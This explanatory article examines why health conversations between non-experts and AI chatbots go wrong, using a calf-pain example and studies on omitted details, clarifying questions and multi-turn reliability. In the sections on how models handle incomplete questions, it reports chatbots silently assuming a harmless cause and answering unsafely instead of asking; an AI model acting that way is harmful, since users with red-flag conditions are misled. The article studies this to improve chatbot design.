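# How conversations between non-expert users and AI chatbots break down

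## Why good advice depends on the conversation

A conversation between a non-expert user and an AI chatbot breaks down when the user makes a wrong or dangerous decision even though the system contained the knowledge needed for a better one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models. Companies train these programs to continue text, using enormous amounts of writing on subjects including medicine, law and finance, and then train them further to answer questions. A person with a sore leg or an eviction notice can get at that knowledge only through a conversation, which can go wrong in many ways. Most research on these failures concerns health.

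OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week were bringing health-related questions to ChatGPT in July 2026, up from the 230 million reported in January in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). These are the company's own counts, and they include questions about healthy routines as well as illness. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) gives a better idea of what people want to know. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that 34 per cent used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25 per cent to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15 per cent to help decide whether to see a doctor. That last use is triage, which means deciding how urgently a problem needs care, and from whom.

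"Non-expert" here means someone without professional training in the subject of their question, even if they are skilled with computers. A software engineer asking about chest pain is a non-expert, and so is a surgeon asking about a lease. Non-experts can have any level of general education. In the Pew survey, 44 per cent of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23 per cent of people with no more than a high school education.

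### What the model has to go on

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how probable each possible continuation is, given all the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. That text includes the company's standing instructions, the messages so far, and whatever the user has uploaded or the chatbot has stored about the user. Nothing else about the user enters the calculation, so a limp that isn't mentioned or shown there can't affect the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning or search the web before they answer, which adds text about the subject but no new facts about the user. When a fact about the user is missing, the answer is based on what is usual in cases with similar descriptions.

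In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a chatbot which stretches help a calf cramp. She does not mention that one leg is swollen, that she took a nine-hour flight four days ago, or that she takes a contraceptive pill. Each detail might mean little alone, but together they suggest a possible blood clot in a deep vein of the leg, which can break loose and travel to the lungs. She needs a doctor to examine the leg promptly, and a list of stretches may delay that.

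The missing facts are context, the facts about a user's situation that a good answer depends on. The swelling is also a red flag, a detail that signals possible serious danger and should change the advice, and the flight and the pill make it more concerning. The woman thinks she has a cramp, so it doesn't occur to her to mention last week's flight. Thousands of people with overworked muscles could send the model the same question, and for nearly all of them the stretches would be a good answer.

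Stored information can fill part of the gap. US users of ChatGPT can now choose to connect their medical records and data from Apple's health app. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that they can also add or correct their conditions and medications, and that ChatGPT can carry some facts from one conversation into later ones as "memories". In the calf-pain case, a connected record might well list the pill. The flight would appear only if she had mentioned it in another chat, and swelling that began this week would probably not appear at all. OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, and may still list a drug the patient has stopped taking. Some people are also reluctant to share this information. Among people in the Pew survey who used chatbots for health, 29 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable giving a chatbot personal health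 information, and 26 per cent said not too comfortable or not at all.

It is unclear how many users realise that the model works from text alone. Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, note that nobody has yet done a population-wide study of the public's understanding of generative AI. In 2024 they watched 27 people look for health information, including on questions of their own. One participant wanted to know whether to take two antibiotic tablets after skipping one, and another whether a jellyfish sting called for a hospital. Both questions are short and clear, but neither can be answered safely without facts it leaves out, such as which antibiotic it was or how the person who was stung is breathing.

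### How experts question laypeople

Doctors have the same difficulty with patients, and they deal with it by taking a history instead of relying on what the patient volunteers. This structured interview starts with the complaint (when it began, where exactly it hurts, what makes it worse) and goes on to earlier illnesses, medicines, family and recent events. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which reports Google studies of chatbots that ask for missing details, points out that health professionals train for this and take practical exams in it, whereas laypeople who want to know the cause of a symptom may not know what to share. A doctor who heard "calf cramp" would ask whether it was one leg or both, look at the leg, and ask about travel and medicines. The woman could answer these questions without knowing why they mattered.

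Other professions have similar habits. Freeman and Ruparel (2025), in *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, interviewed 26 experts from several fields about the hard questions non-experts bring them, and found three recurring strategies. Experts "zoom in" to get details when a request is broad. They "zoom out" to what the person is trying to achieve when the question is too narrow or rests on an assumption. They "reframe" the question when it misrepresents the real need or leaves it unstated. These strategies overlap (Sayres and colleagues, summarising the same work, file false assumptions under reframing), and one reply can use all three. Asked which stretch to do, a physiotherapist might zoom in on the swelling, zoom out to the aim of getting rid of the pain safely, and reframe the question because it assumes the trouble is a cramp. The interviews record what experts say they do, which may be tidier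 than what they do in practice.

Sayres and colleagues reproduce a real conversation that shows how much a simple question can leave out. The user asked for the normal range of platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form. The chatbot's first reply asked for the result of any recent blood test, any symptoms, and any conditions or medicines that might affect the count. The user gave only the count, 642,000, which is above normal. Over the next two messages the user ruled out recent infections, surgery and injuries, and then inflammatory disease. Although the chatbot had asked about medicines at the start, the user did not mention taking hydroxyurea, a drug that doctors prescribe to bring high platelet counts down, until the fifth message. In the sixth, the user added that a haematologist had measured 425,000 at the last appointment. The user was therefore a patient already under treatment,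 whose count had risen by half since that appointment, though the first message had looked like a request for a reference range.

Part of that delay may come from typing. In a consulting room, experts can see from a patient's face whether they have understood a question. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians who moved to text combined two questions into one, which patients found harder to answer concisely. Human experts also ask less when they write. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compared physicians' written replies to representative health conversations with those of several models. The physicians had unlimited time and the internet but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians judged the replies. The physicians who wrote replies failed to seek needed context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model for ChatGPT's free users. OpenAI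 was testing its own product, and writing one reply to a written exchange is different from interviewing a patient, where another question takes only a few seconds. Still, the result is evidence against the simple view that experts ask questions and chatbots don't. History-taking works because the expert has several turns and the patient expects questions.

### Six steps from question to decision

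A conversation with a chatbot has no such fixed form, but it passes through steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. The user supplies details. The woman with the calf pain gives one symptom and a diagnosis of her own, and leaves out the facts that matter most.
2. The model interprets them. It may accept "cramp" as settled, or it may ask a clarifying question, meaning a specific question whose answer could change its advice: "Is one calf more swollen than the other?"
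3. The user follows up. A follow-up is any message after the model's first answer. If she asks how long to hold each stretch, the conversation moves further from the danger; if she remarks that her sock feels tight on that side, it moves closer.
4. The model's final answer is safe or unsafe. An unsafe answer is one that could cause harm if she followed it, through what it says or through what it leaves out. A list of stretches with no word about swelling is unsafe for her even if every stretch on it is sound.
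5. The user judges the answer. She decides how far to believe it and whether to check it anywhere else.
6. The user acts. She stretches and waits, or she calls a doctor.

Real conversations loop through the first three steps several times, or stop after one answer. Judging an answer and acting on it are also less closely linked than the list suggests. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of these, 48 per cent said they had followed the advice and only 19 per cent had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so these early users were more cautious about acting on chatbots' advice but did not check it more. The sample of 63 is small, and chatbots have since become much better and more widely used.

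The last step depends on things outside the conversation too. Fox 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports Gallup's estimate, based on a poll, that 14 million people had skipped a visit to a doctor because of what AI told them. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, so the figure doesn't measure harm. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, more than 40 per cent said they could not or would not pay for a doctor's visit. A chatbot can correctly tell such a person to see a doctor, and they still may not go.

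### How the losses add up

Because a good outcome normally needs every step to go well, moderate losses at each one become a large loss overall. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. For simplicity, leave follow-ups aside and fold the rest into four steps. Suppose that users supply the decisive details 70 per cent of the time, that the model turns those details into a safe answer 90 per cent of the time, that users judge the answer rightly 80 per cent of the time, and that they then act on it 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all four go well is

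0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.40.

Of 1,000 conversations, 700 get past the first step, 630 past the second, 504 past the third and about 403 past the last. Each step succeeds at least 70 per cent of the time, but only about two in five conversations get past all of them.

The calculation also explains why a better model may help its users less than expected. If the model always gave a safe answer when it had the details, the total would rise only from 40 to 45 per cent. If it instead stayed at 90 per cent but asked a clarifying question that recovered the missing details in half of the conversations where the user left them out, the first step would succeed 85 per cent of the time instead of 70, and the total would rise to 49 per cent. These numbers are invented and others could give a different ranking, so they are not evidence that asking questions helps more than improving the model's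 knowledge. But a test that gives the model every relevant fact at the outset measures only one factor in the product.

In real conversations, success at one step is related to success at the next. Multiplying the percentages is still correct if each one describes only the conversations that got through the earlier steps. Researchers seldom have such figures. They usually measure each step separately, on different people with different questions, and multiplying those results assumes that the steps are independent.

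Users' knowledge of health very likely affects how often these conversations succeed. If half of all users are well informed, they might succeed at their three steps 90, 95 and 95 per cent of the time, while the other half manage 50, 65 and 65. The averages are still 70, 80 and 80, and the model still succeeds 90 per cent of the time with both groups. But the overall success rate is now 46 per cent instead of 40, with about 73 per cent of conversations ending well in the first group and 19 per cent in the second.

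One step can also make up for a failure in another. A user who distrusts a bad answer and calls a doctor anyway isn't harmed by it, and even if a user doesn't mention swelling, the model may still add that a swollen calf needs urgent attention. But an early failure can also make a later one more likely. If the woman leaves out the swelling and the model gives her a clear set of calf stretches, she has little reason to doubt the answer, since it is what she asked for.

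## Which details users include and which they leave out

The woman with the calf pain could open the conversation in many ways. Here are three:

- a search-style message: "calf cramp stretches"
- a chatty message: "I've had a cramp in my calf for two days and my leg feels a bit strange. I'm 34, I run twice a week, I drink plenty of water and I bought new running shoes last month. Which stretches would help?"
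- a complete message: "My left calf has hurt for two days and it is more swollen than the right one. I flew for nine hours four days ago and I take the contraceptive pill. What should I do?"

| Fact | Search-style | Chatty | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calf pain | As "cramp" | As "cramp" | Yes |
| How long it has lasted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swelling in one leg | No | As "a bit strange" | Yes |
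| Recent long flight | No | No | Yes |
| Contraceptive pill | No | No | Yes |
| Running, water, shoes | No | Yes | No |

The chatty message is the longest, with 41 words compared to 35 in the complete one. The woman put some effort into writing it, but she chose the details that would matter if she had a cramp.

It has four separate faults. It omits the flight and the pill. It is vague about the swelling. It contains a wrong detail, because "cramp" is her guess at the cause and she presents it as a symptom. And it contains irrelevant details, the water and the shoes, which have no bearing on a clot but make a muscle problem look more likely. Some of these faults are much easier to spot than others. Anyone who reads "a bit strange" can ask what is strange about it, but nothing in the message marks the place where the flight should be, and "cramp" looks like an ordinary fact. (Typos and an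 anxious tone can also affect a model's answer, but they don't take facts out of the message.)

### Why people leave facts out

Users often don't know which facts matter. For *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 primary care staff and 12 patients in Sweden in early 2023. All had experience with an application that questions patients in an automated chat, then sends staff a report on the symptoms, their urgency and possible diagnoses. The application uses a Bayesian network, not a language model, to revise the probability of each diagnosis as answers come in. Staff and patients agreed that patients do not always know what a clinician needs to hear. One member of staff added that patients may not answer properly when a question seems irrelevant to them. Asking for a fact therefore doesn't guarantee getting it, especially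 if the patient can't see the point of the question. One patient complained that the application, unlike a clinician, did not explain why it needed certain information.

The application could also lose facts that patients knew to be important. One patient said that a little word like "pregnant" gets lost when each question allows only a line for the answer. With only twelve volunteers, nine of them with higher education, the study can't show how often any of this happens, but the staff, who see far more patients, described many of the same problems. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, gives the same main reason for incomplete first messages.

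People can be unsure what to include even with the facts in front of them. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues gave 15 people two invented health scenarios each and asked them to think aloud while consulting a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The scenario stayed on the screen beside the chat, but nine of the 15 still had trouble deciding how to begin and which details to give. One wondered whether to start with a few symptoms or the entire medical history. Real patients have a harder job because they have to pick out the facts themselves, without a written scenario.

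People who have already settled on an explanation have less reason to search their memory of that week for other details. The woman "knows" she has a cramp, so she thinks about exercise and water. Something similar may happen with serious illness. *Oral symptom assessment tools in patients with advanced cancer* suggests that patients may not mention a symptom if they think it is inevitable or untreatable. For example, a patient might not report a dry mouth because they assume it is part of having cancer.

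Search engines have also taught people to write short queries. When Wardle and colleagues asked people how they would find out whether a herbal remedy works, one said they would Google "St. John's wort depression". St John's wort interacts with many prescription drugs, and the query doesn't mention any, but it is still a sensible search because the results will probably include a list of interactions that the searcher can check for their own medicines. A chatbot writes a single answer for the person asking, so the person has to include details like these in the question. The habit of writing short queries may fade with practice, since most of the participants who were new to ChatGPT soon reworded their prompts and became more conversational.

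Other users expect the chatbot to ask them for details. One of Ramesh and colleagues' participants planned to start with the most worrying symptom "and then wait and see what questions it asks me". This works well with a doctor. *Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners* counted 1,984 direct questions about current symptoms in 212 consultations, or about nine per consultation. More than three-quarters were closed questions, which patients could answer with yes, no or one of the suggested answers. But in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, chatbots tended to list possible explanations and add an occasional question, while physicians' first replies to patients online were often a series of questions. A user who is waiting for questions may get a full answer instead and assume the chatbot had enough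 information.

People who are used to writing to their own doctor may expect a chatbot to know even more about them. *In-Context Learning for Preserving Patient Privacy* (2024) points out that messages between patients and doctors leave out a great deal because the two seem to know each other. The doctor can look up the patient's age and medicines in the record, but a chatbot without access to that record can't.

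Some omissions are deliberate. Four of the 15 people in Ramesh and colleagues' study avoided personal details and asked broad questions such as "what are common causes of stomach pain?" Five others were willing to share details but wanted to test the chatbot first with questions they already knew the answer to. If the replies didn't match their expectations, they disclosed nothing more. Participants were asking about invented people's symptoms, so they may be more guarded about their own, or less guarded when they badly need an answer. Some users worry about what happens to their information later. A participant in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) said: "A human might eventually forget what I say, but a chatbot will never forget." Patients in the Swedish study also worried about storage and whether their answers could affect them in future. The woman with the calf pain might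 know that medicines matter and still not want to type that she takes the pill.

People also forget details. *Development of the Sinus Headache Screener*, a paper on a facial pain questionnaire, reports that some patients shown a table of symptoms recognised ones they had experienced but had not mentioned in the preceding interview.

The reasons users give vague or wrong details differ from the reasons they leave details out. In a study by Ramesh and colleagues, 11 of the 15 participants struggled to describe bodily sensations in words the chatbot would interpret as they intended. Some tried several phrases in turn, such as "heavy head", "head pressure" and "tight band around my head". Another specified that dizziness meant faintness, not spinning, a distinction doctors also make. These participants had noticed the symptom and wanted to report it, so they needed help finding words rather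 than deciding what was relevant.

Some users give wrong details deliberately. Patients in the Swedish study exaggerated their symptoms because they feared that the application would never let them through to a clinician, and one expected it to send them to a website with sleep advice instead. Staff had also noticed the exaggeration. This motive matters mainly where a chatbot controls access to care, which ChatGPT does not do for someone consulting it at home.

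### Do people tell a chatbot less than a doctor?

In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in 2026, Moritz Reis and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to write symptom reports for either an AI chatbot or a human physician. The simulated reports covered two common problems, unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. A language model then rated how useful each report would be for a first judgement of urgency, using scoring that physicians had validated. Reports for the chatbot scored lower. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6 for the physician, according to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026). Among participants who had the symptoms at the time, reports for the chatbot also scored lower.

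The researchers think a likely reason is that people expect an AI to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular to their case. They also mention doubts about the chatbot's diagnostic ability and worries about privacy. Because participants were randomly assigned, there is good evidence that the difference came from who people thought would read their messages, but the study doesn't show which of these reasons was responsible.

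Reports written for a chatbot were about 27 characters, or a tenth, shorter than those written for physicians. That could be enough to lose a decisive fact ("my neck is stiff" takes 16 characters), but even the reports for physicians were only two or three sentences long. People would therefore probably omit most of the details missing from a typical chatbot message even if they were writing to a physician.

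### What questions bring out

Studies that ask patients an open question and then a more specific one indicate how much a brief opening leaves out. *Self-Reported Hindering Health Complaints of Community-Dwelling Older Persons* cites earlier research in which people named about half of their reported conditions when asked an opening question, and more than a third only after seeing a card with examples. In *Comparing early signs and basic symptoms as methods for predicting psychotic relapse*, a small study of people with psychosis, 69.6 per cent reported at least one subtle early symptom when researchers read out a checklist, against 34.8 per cent in an in-depth interview. So even a long conversation can miss symptoms that people report when asked about them specifically. Patients in Danish palliative care also report fewer symptoms in answer to open questions than in systematic assessments,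 according to *Symptoms and problems reported by patients with non-cancer diseases through open-ended questions*.

A list of symptoms can remind people of ones they have forgotten, give words to those who lack them, and show that a symptom is worth mentioning. *The hermeneutics of symptoms* adds that a question on a list signals that it is safe to talk about an experience that might otherwise seem taboo. But recording more symptoms doesn't always make a history better, because people may say yes to a symptom they barely have, and most of the extra items will not change the advice. These studies also mostly involved older or seriously ill people who were speaking to staff or filling in forms.

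Better evidence that the missing facts matter comes from a trial in which the same model interviewed some people and not others. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, recruited users of Google's Fitbit app, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation about their symptoms with one of five randomly assigned chatbots, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. One chatbot let the user guide the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four were told to draw out more information by asking either the standard questions of a medical history or questions the model chose itself. The researchers counted a result as accurate if the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant later reported receiving from a clinician.

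Each of the four interviewing chatbots was more accurate than the user-guided one, by about 28 per cent on average. The model's medical knowledge was the same in all five and only the conversation differed, so the most likely explanation is that users had useful facts that they gave only when the chatbot asked. The main weakness is that only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, they did so from memory, and some of the diagnoses may have been wrong. Accurate diagnosis also doesn't show that a chatbot gives safe advice about what to do next.

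### Education, language and health literacy

People with less education or a poorer command of the language may leave out more. Staff and patients in the Swedish study believed that language and technical skills affected what patients managed to report, and some patients said they had learned which keywords to use from similar applications. But Steerling and colleagues did not measure health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information), and they name this as a limitation. They also interviewed only people proficient in Swedish, which excluded the patients most likely to have trouble.

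Ramesh and colleagues required participants to have fluent English and at least a high school education. All four participants who had never used an AI chatbot struggled to describe symptoms clearly, but one who used AI most of the time was just as unsure where to begin. Four of the five participants over 65 recalled the questions doctors usually asked them (when a symptom began, how often it happens, how bad it is) and used them as a checklist. Years of being a patient may therefore help more than skill with computers, although four people are far too few to establish this.

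Voice assistants can also miss details that the user has supplied. In Wardle and colleagues' study, a native Chinese speaker found that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, did not recognise their accent. Breda and colleagues had no data on participants' education in the large Fitbit trial, so it can't show how much education matters. People with the least access to doctors plausibly also give chatbots the least information, but none of these studies measured this.

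### What a missing sentence costs

Zada, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of leaving out information in *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis*. For their method, EvalPrompt, they took 94 sample questions from the first stage of the US medical licensing exam, deleted the multiple-choice options and reworded each as an open question. They put these to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times. Three experts and three non-experts compared each reply with the official answer. All six judged 29 of the 94 replies correct, or 31 per cent. Individual assessors accepted between 39 and 51, so the 31 per cent figure reflects disagreement among the assessors as well as the model's mistakes.

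The researchers then made 152 shortened versions of those 29 questions, each with one sentence removed. They always kept the final sentence, which contained the question itself. All six assessors judged the replies to 92 versions correct, or 61 per cent. Zada and colleagues call the model robust because this just passes their threshold of 60 per cent. A patient might disagree, since GPT-4 had answered all 29 questions correctly with the full text, but with one sentence missing, the assessors no longer all agreed that it was right in about four versions out of ten.

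This result may apply only loosely to real users, partly because the model is old. The method also removes each sentence in turn, giving trivial and decisive ones equal weight, whereas real users tend to leave out facts whose importance they don't recognize. Zada and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts contain far more detail than an ordinary person would type. Some of the questions also have little to do with self-diagnosis, including the one they print as an example, which is about the statistical distribution of white blood cell counts in a sample of 100 people.

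The problem persists with newer models. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-6 models with programs that simulate patients. The models scored 9 to 12 points higher with a receptive, informed patient than with one who left more unsaid. In one pair of conversations about eyesight, the informed patient volunteered a history of uncorrected long-sightedness and later some measurements, and the model used them. In the other conversation, the model did what the patient asked but did not obtain some of the missing history. The two simulated patients differ in manner as well as in what they disclose, so the gap does not measure the effect of omission alone.

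### Incomplete questions outside medicine

People normally leave things unsaid when they use language, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes from earlier work in linguistics. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such omissions in prompts that software developers write for their own products. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing goods for sale. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether three models, all now superseded, also met the other ten.

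In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98 per cent of its outputs. The figure was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent for conditional ones, which apply only in some circumstances. A travel adviser, for instance, should mention visas only if the trip crosses a border. Default behaviour that suits most cases is therefore least reliable in unusual ones. Medical red flags are conditional in much the same way, because most people with a sore calf don't need a warning about clots.

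A capable model can often work out a sensible instruction when a developer leaves one out, but users leave out facts about themselves, which are harder to infer. A model that can work out that a trip to China may require a visa still can't work out that this particular woman spent nine hours on a plane.

Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for ordinary users, because they usually write a prompt to use once and need only one satisfactory answer. That is reasonable for a holiday itinerary, where the traveller can see what is wrong and ask again, but less so when the user can't recognise a bad answer, as with the calf stretches.

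Legal and financial questions can go wrong in the same way, although Yang and colleagues did not test any. Suppose a tenant asks, "Can my landlord evict me for paying late?" and doesn't mention a court notice that arrived eight days ago and requires a response within ten days. Even with a good general explanation of eviction law, the tenant might miss the deadline. The tenant thinks the question is about late rent, just as the woman thinks hers is about a cramp.

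### Would better prompts solve the problem?

Teaching users to write better prompts could plausibly help with vagueness and with the habits people bring from search engines, though whether such lessons work is a separate question. The complete calf-pain message is 35 words long and uses no medical vocabulary. Many of the messages described above would be better if users wrote full sentences, described symptoms precisely and didn't wait for questions. The Würzburg researchers recommend that developers show users examples of good symptom descriptions.

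They help much less when someone doesn't know that a fact matters. If the woman follows the advice to "include all relevant details", she will write the chatty message, because she considers running, water and shoes relevant. That message already says how long the pain has lasted, so the older participants' checklist of when, how often and how bad might add a pain score, but it would still leave out the flight and the pill. "Include everything" would cover both, but she would have to describe her whole week, with no way of knowing when to stop.

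A more specific checklist would do better. If it asked about swelling, medicines and recent travel, she would probably mention all three. The Fitbit trial offers some support for this, because the chatbot that asked everyone the same questions also beat the user-guided one. So the list doesn't always have to fit the individual case, but someone with medical knowledge has to write it, and a tenant would need a different one. The wording also matters. The fixed questions in the trial covered existing risk factors, and a woman who doesn't know that the pill can raise the risk of clots might truthfully say she has none.

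Users can also make a general request without knowing the subject. One of Ramesh and colleagues' participants told the chatbot to "ask me all the questions you need to help with my health condition". The model then chooses what to ask, and it can do this better than the user. When the chatbot replied with an overwhelming list, participants asked for one question at a time. The general request is probably the most useful sentence a non-expert could learn, but people are likely to use it only when they suspect that something is missing. The woman who wants stretches for a cramp believes her message is already complete.

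## What the model does with an incomplete question

The model has to reply to the chatty message from the woman with calf pain without knowing about the flight or the pill, and the only hint of swelling is the phrase "a bit strange". *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* sorts models' replies to incomplete questions into seven kinds. Apart from refusals and empty replies, these can be grouped into four options.

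| Option | Possible reply | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Is one calf more swollen than the other?" | She answers, and answers correctly |
| Answer conditionally | "If your calves look the same, try these stretches. If one is swollen, see a doctor today." | She reads the condition and checks her leg |
| Answer in general terms | "Calf pain can come from a cramp, a strain or, less often, a blood clot." | She works out which applies to her |
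| Silently assume | "Here are five stretches for a calf cramp." | The guess is correct |

Many replies mix these, for instance by listing stretches and then asking about swelling.

A clarifying question is useful only if the user can answer it. The woman can answer the one about swelling by looking at her leg. But every question delays help, and some people will leave before the last one. A conditional answer avoids this delay and works well when one or two facts matter. It becomes unwieldy with more, because three yes-or-no facts (swelling, flight, pill) make 8 combinations and six make 64. The model can group them ("if any of these is true, see a doctor today"), but the user still has to apply the conditions, and someone who calls her leg "a bit strange" may not decide that it is swollen.

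A general answer is seldom wrong, but it doesn't help the user decide what to do. If the model instead assumes a harmless cause, such as a cramp, without saying so, most people get exactly what they asked for, but the few it harms can't see that it has assumed anything. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, describe a patient who asks about "period bleeding". The chatbot answers as if she were young and menstruating, and never asks whether she has been through menopause, after which any bleeding needs investigation. They class this as "missing history taking".

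### Why models tend to answer at once

When a question is incomplete, models usually seem to assume the missing details without telling the user. In four of the six tasks in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, models mostly attempted a complete answer on the first turn, when they had been given only the general request.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same habit in logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The models asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, and users in 6 per cent of theirs. The paper's main finding, that models are three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, comes from comparing the models with their users. But the people who played the assistant also asked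 for clarification in only 2 per cent of their turns, so the finding is weak evidence that a human in the model's place would have asked more often.

The models in the study gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with a model and 3 per cent with a person.

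Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 real opening messages, most of them chosen because a forecasting program predicted that the user would soon have to correct, clarify or add something. One was "What causes tailbone pain?" Seven models, all since replaced, took the initiative in about 2 per cent of the cases that called for it. When no question was necessary, they refrained 96 per cent of the time. A good conditional answer earns no credit, so the test is a little harsh. But when the researchers used the forecasts to tell a small Llama model when to ask, its overall score rose to 54 per cent, while no unaided model exceeded 27 per cent. The model could therefore already ask questions but didn't do so by default.

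A popular explanation for why chat models guess instead of asking a clarifying question is that companies train them on human preferences. A rater reads the conversation so far, compares possible next replies and picks the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give replies like it. A clarifying question does badly in this comparison because its benefit comes later, in an answer the rater never sees, while a reply based on a guess looks complete. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who ask for calf stretches have a blood clot. A rater who prefers the stretches to a question about swelling has picked the more convenient reply for the 990 who don't have one.

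Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested a remedy that follows from this explanation. They used three small models and short factual questions, many of them ambiguous (a question about "football" may concern different sports). They first trained each model to ask clarifying questions. Then they generated several clarifying questions for each case, simulated replies from users who meant different things, and had a model give each user a final answer. Further training favoured the clarifying questions that led most users to the answer they wanted. In a comparison version, the clarifying questions were ranked instead by a scoring program trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the final answers matched what the users expected.

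| Base model | Trained to ask | Plus single-reply ratings | Plus judgement by the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Single-reply ratings changed the scores by −0.6 to 2.4 points, while judging by the later answer raised them by 5.0 to 6.9. Every model in the table had to ask a question each time, so the result shows that single-reply ratings are bad at picking out useful questions, but not that they discourage models from asking. Another experiment comes closer to testing that. Zhang and colleagues let the same three models choose between asking and answering. Before training on later answers, the models asked in 12, 40 and 43 per cent of cases. Afterwards they asked in 56, 57 and 61 per cent, even though the training favoured a direct answer whenever asking and answering did equally well. This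 experiment had no version with single-reply ratings, so the idea that they discourage asking is plausible but only partly tested.

Ratings, too, are probably only part of the cause. Shaikh and colleagues cite research in which models tend to carry out instructions even before anyone trains them to, perhaps because the text they learn from contains so many instructions followed by results.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. An earlier version also had a guideline to state assumptions, according to a list by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That could help the woman, because "I'm assuming this is an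 ordinary cramp" would at least show her the guess. But "as appropriate" leaves open when the model should ask, and the October 2025 passage is about unclear intentions. The woman clearly wants stretches, and the model is missing a fact about her leg.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under this guidance, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of it. Here the instruction is a poor sign because she values her health more than the stretches, and the model would have to ask about the swelling to find that out. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 Instant with physicians suggests that newer models may be better at this.

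### When the facts arrive one at a time

If the model answers first and the woman mentions the flight in her third message, the model could still correct itself. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tests how well models do this. The researchers took 600 complete instructions, mostly from existing tests of programming, arithmetic and writing, and split each into pieces. One instruction is an arithmetic problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and needs 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long until he is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies one fact per message. Like the flight, the melting is a late detail that changes the answer. Someone who answers before hearing about it will say 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours, but melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, so the correct answer is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours.

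The researchers ran each instruction ten times, complete and split, on 15 models, in more than 200,000 conversations. Scores on the split versions were 39 per cent lower on average. Every model did worse on every task, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models that reason at length before answering. Models kept 95 per cent of their score when they received all the pieces together in one message, so rewording did not explain the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, dividing an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

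To describe the loss, the researchers define two quantities for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores from repeated runs, which is roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the distance between a good run and a bad one. Two models with the same average can differ completely on these measures:

| Ten runs of one instruction | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
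|---|---|---|---|
| All score 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All score 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Six score 100, four score 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Splitting the instructions moved the models mainly from the first row towards the third. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Good and bad runs of the same split instruction were typically about 50 points apart. Two women who typed identical messages in the same order could therefore get very different advice without knowing it, because each would see only her own conversation.

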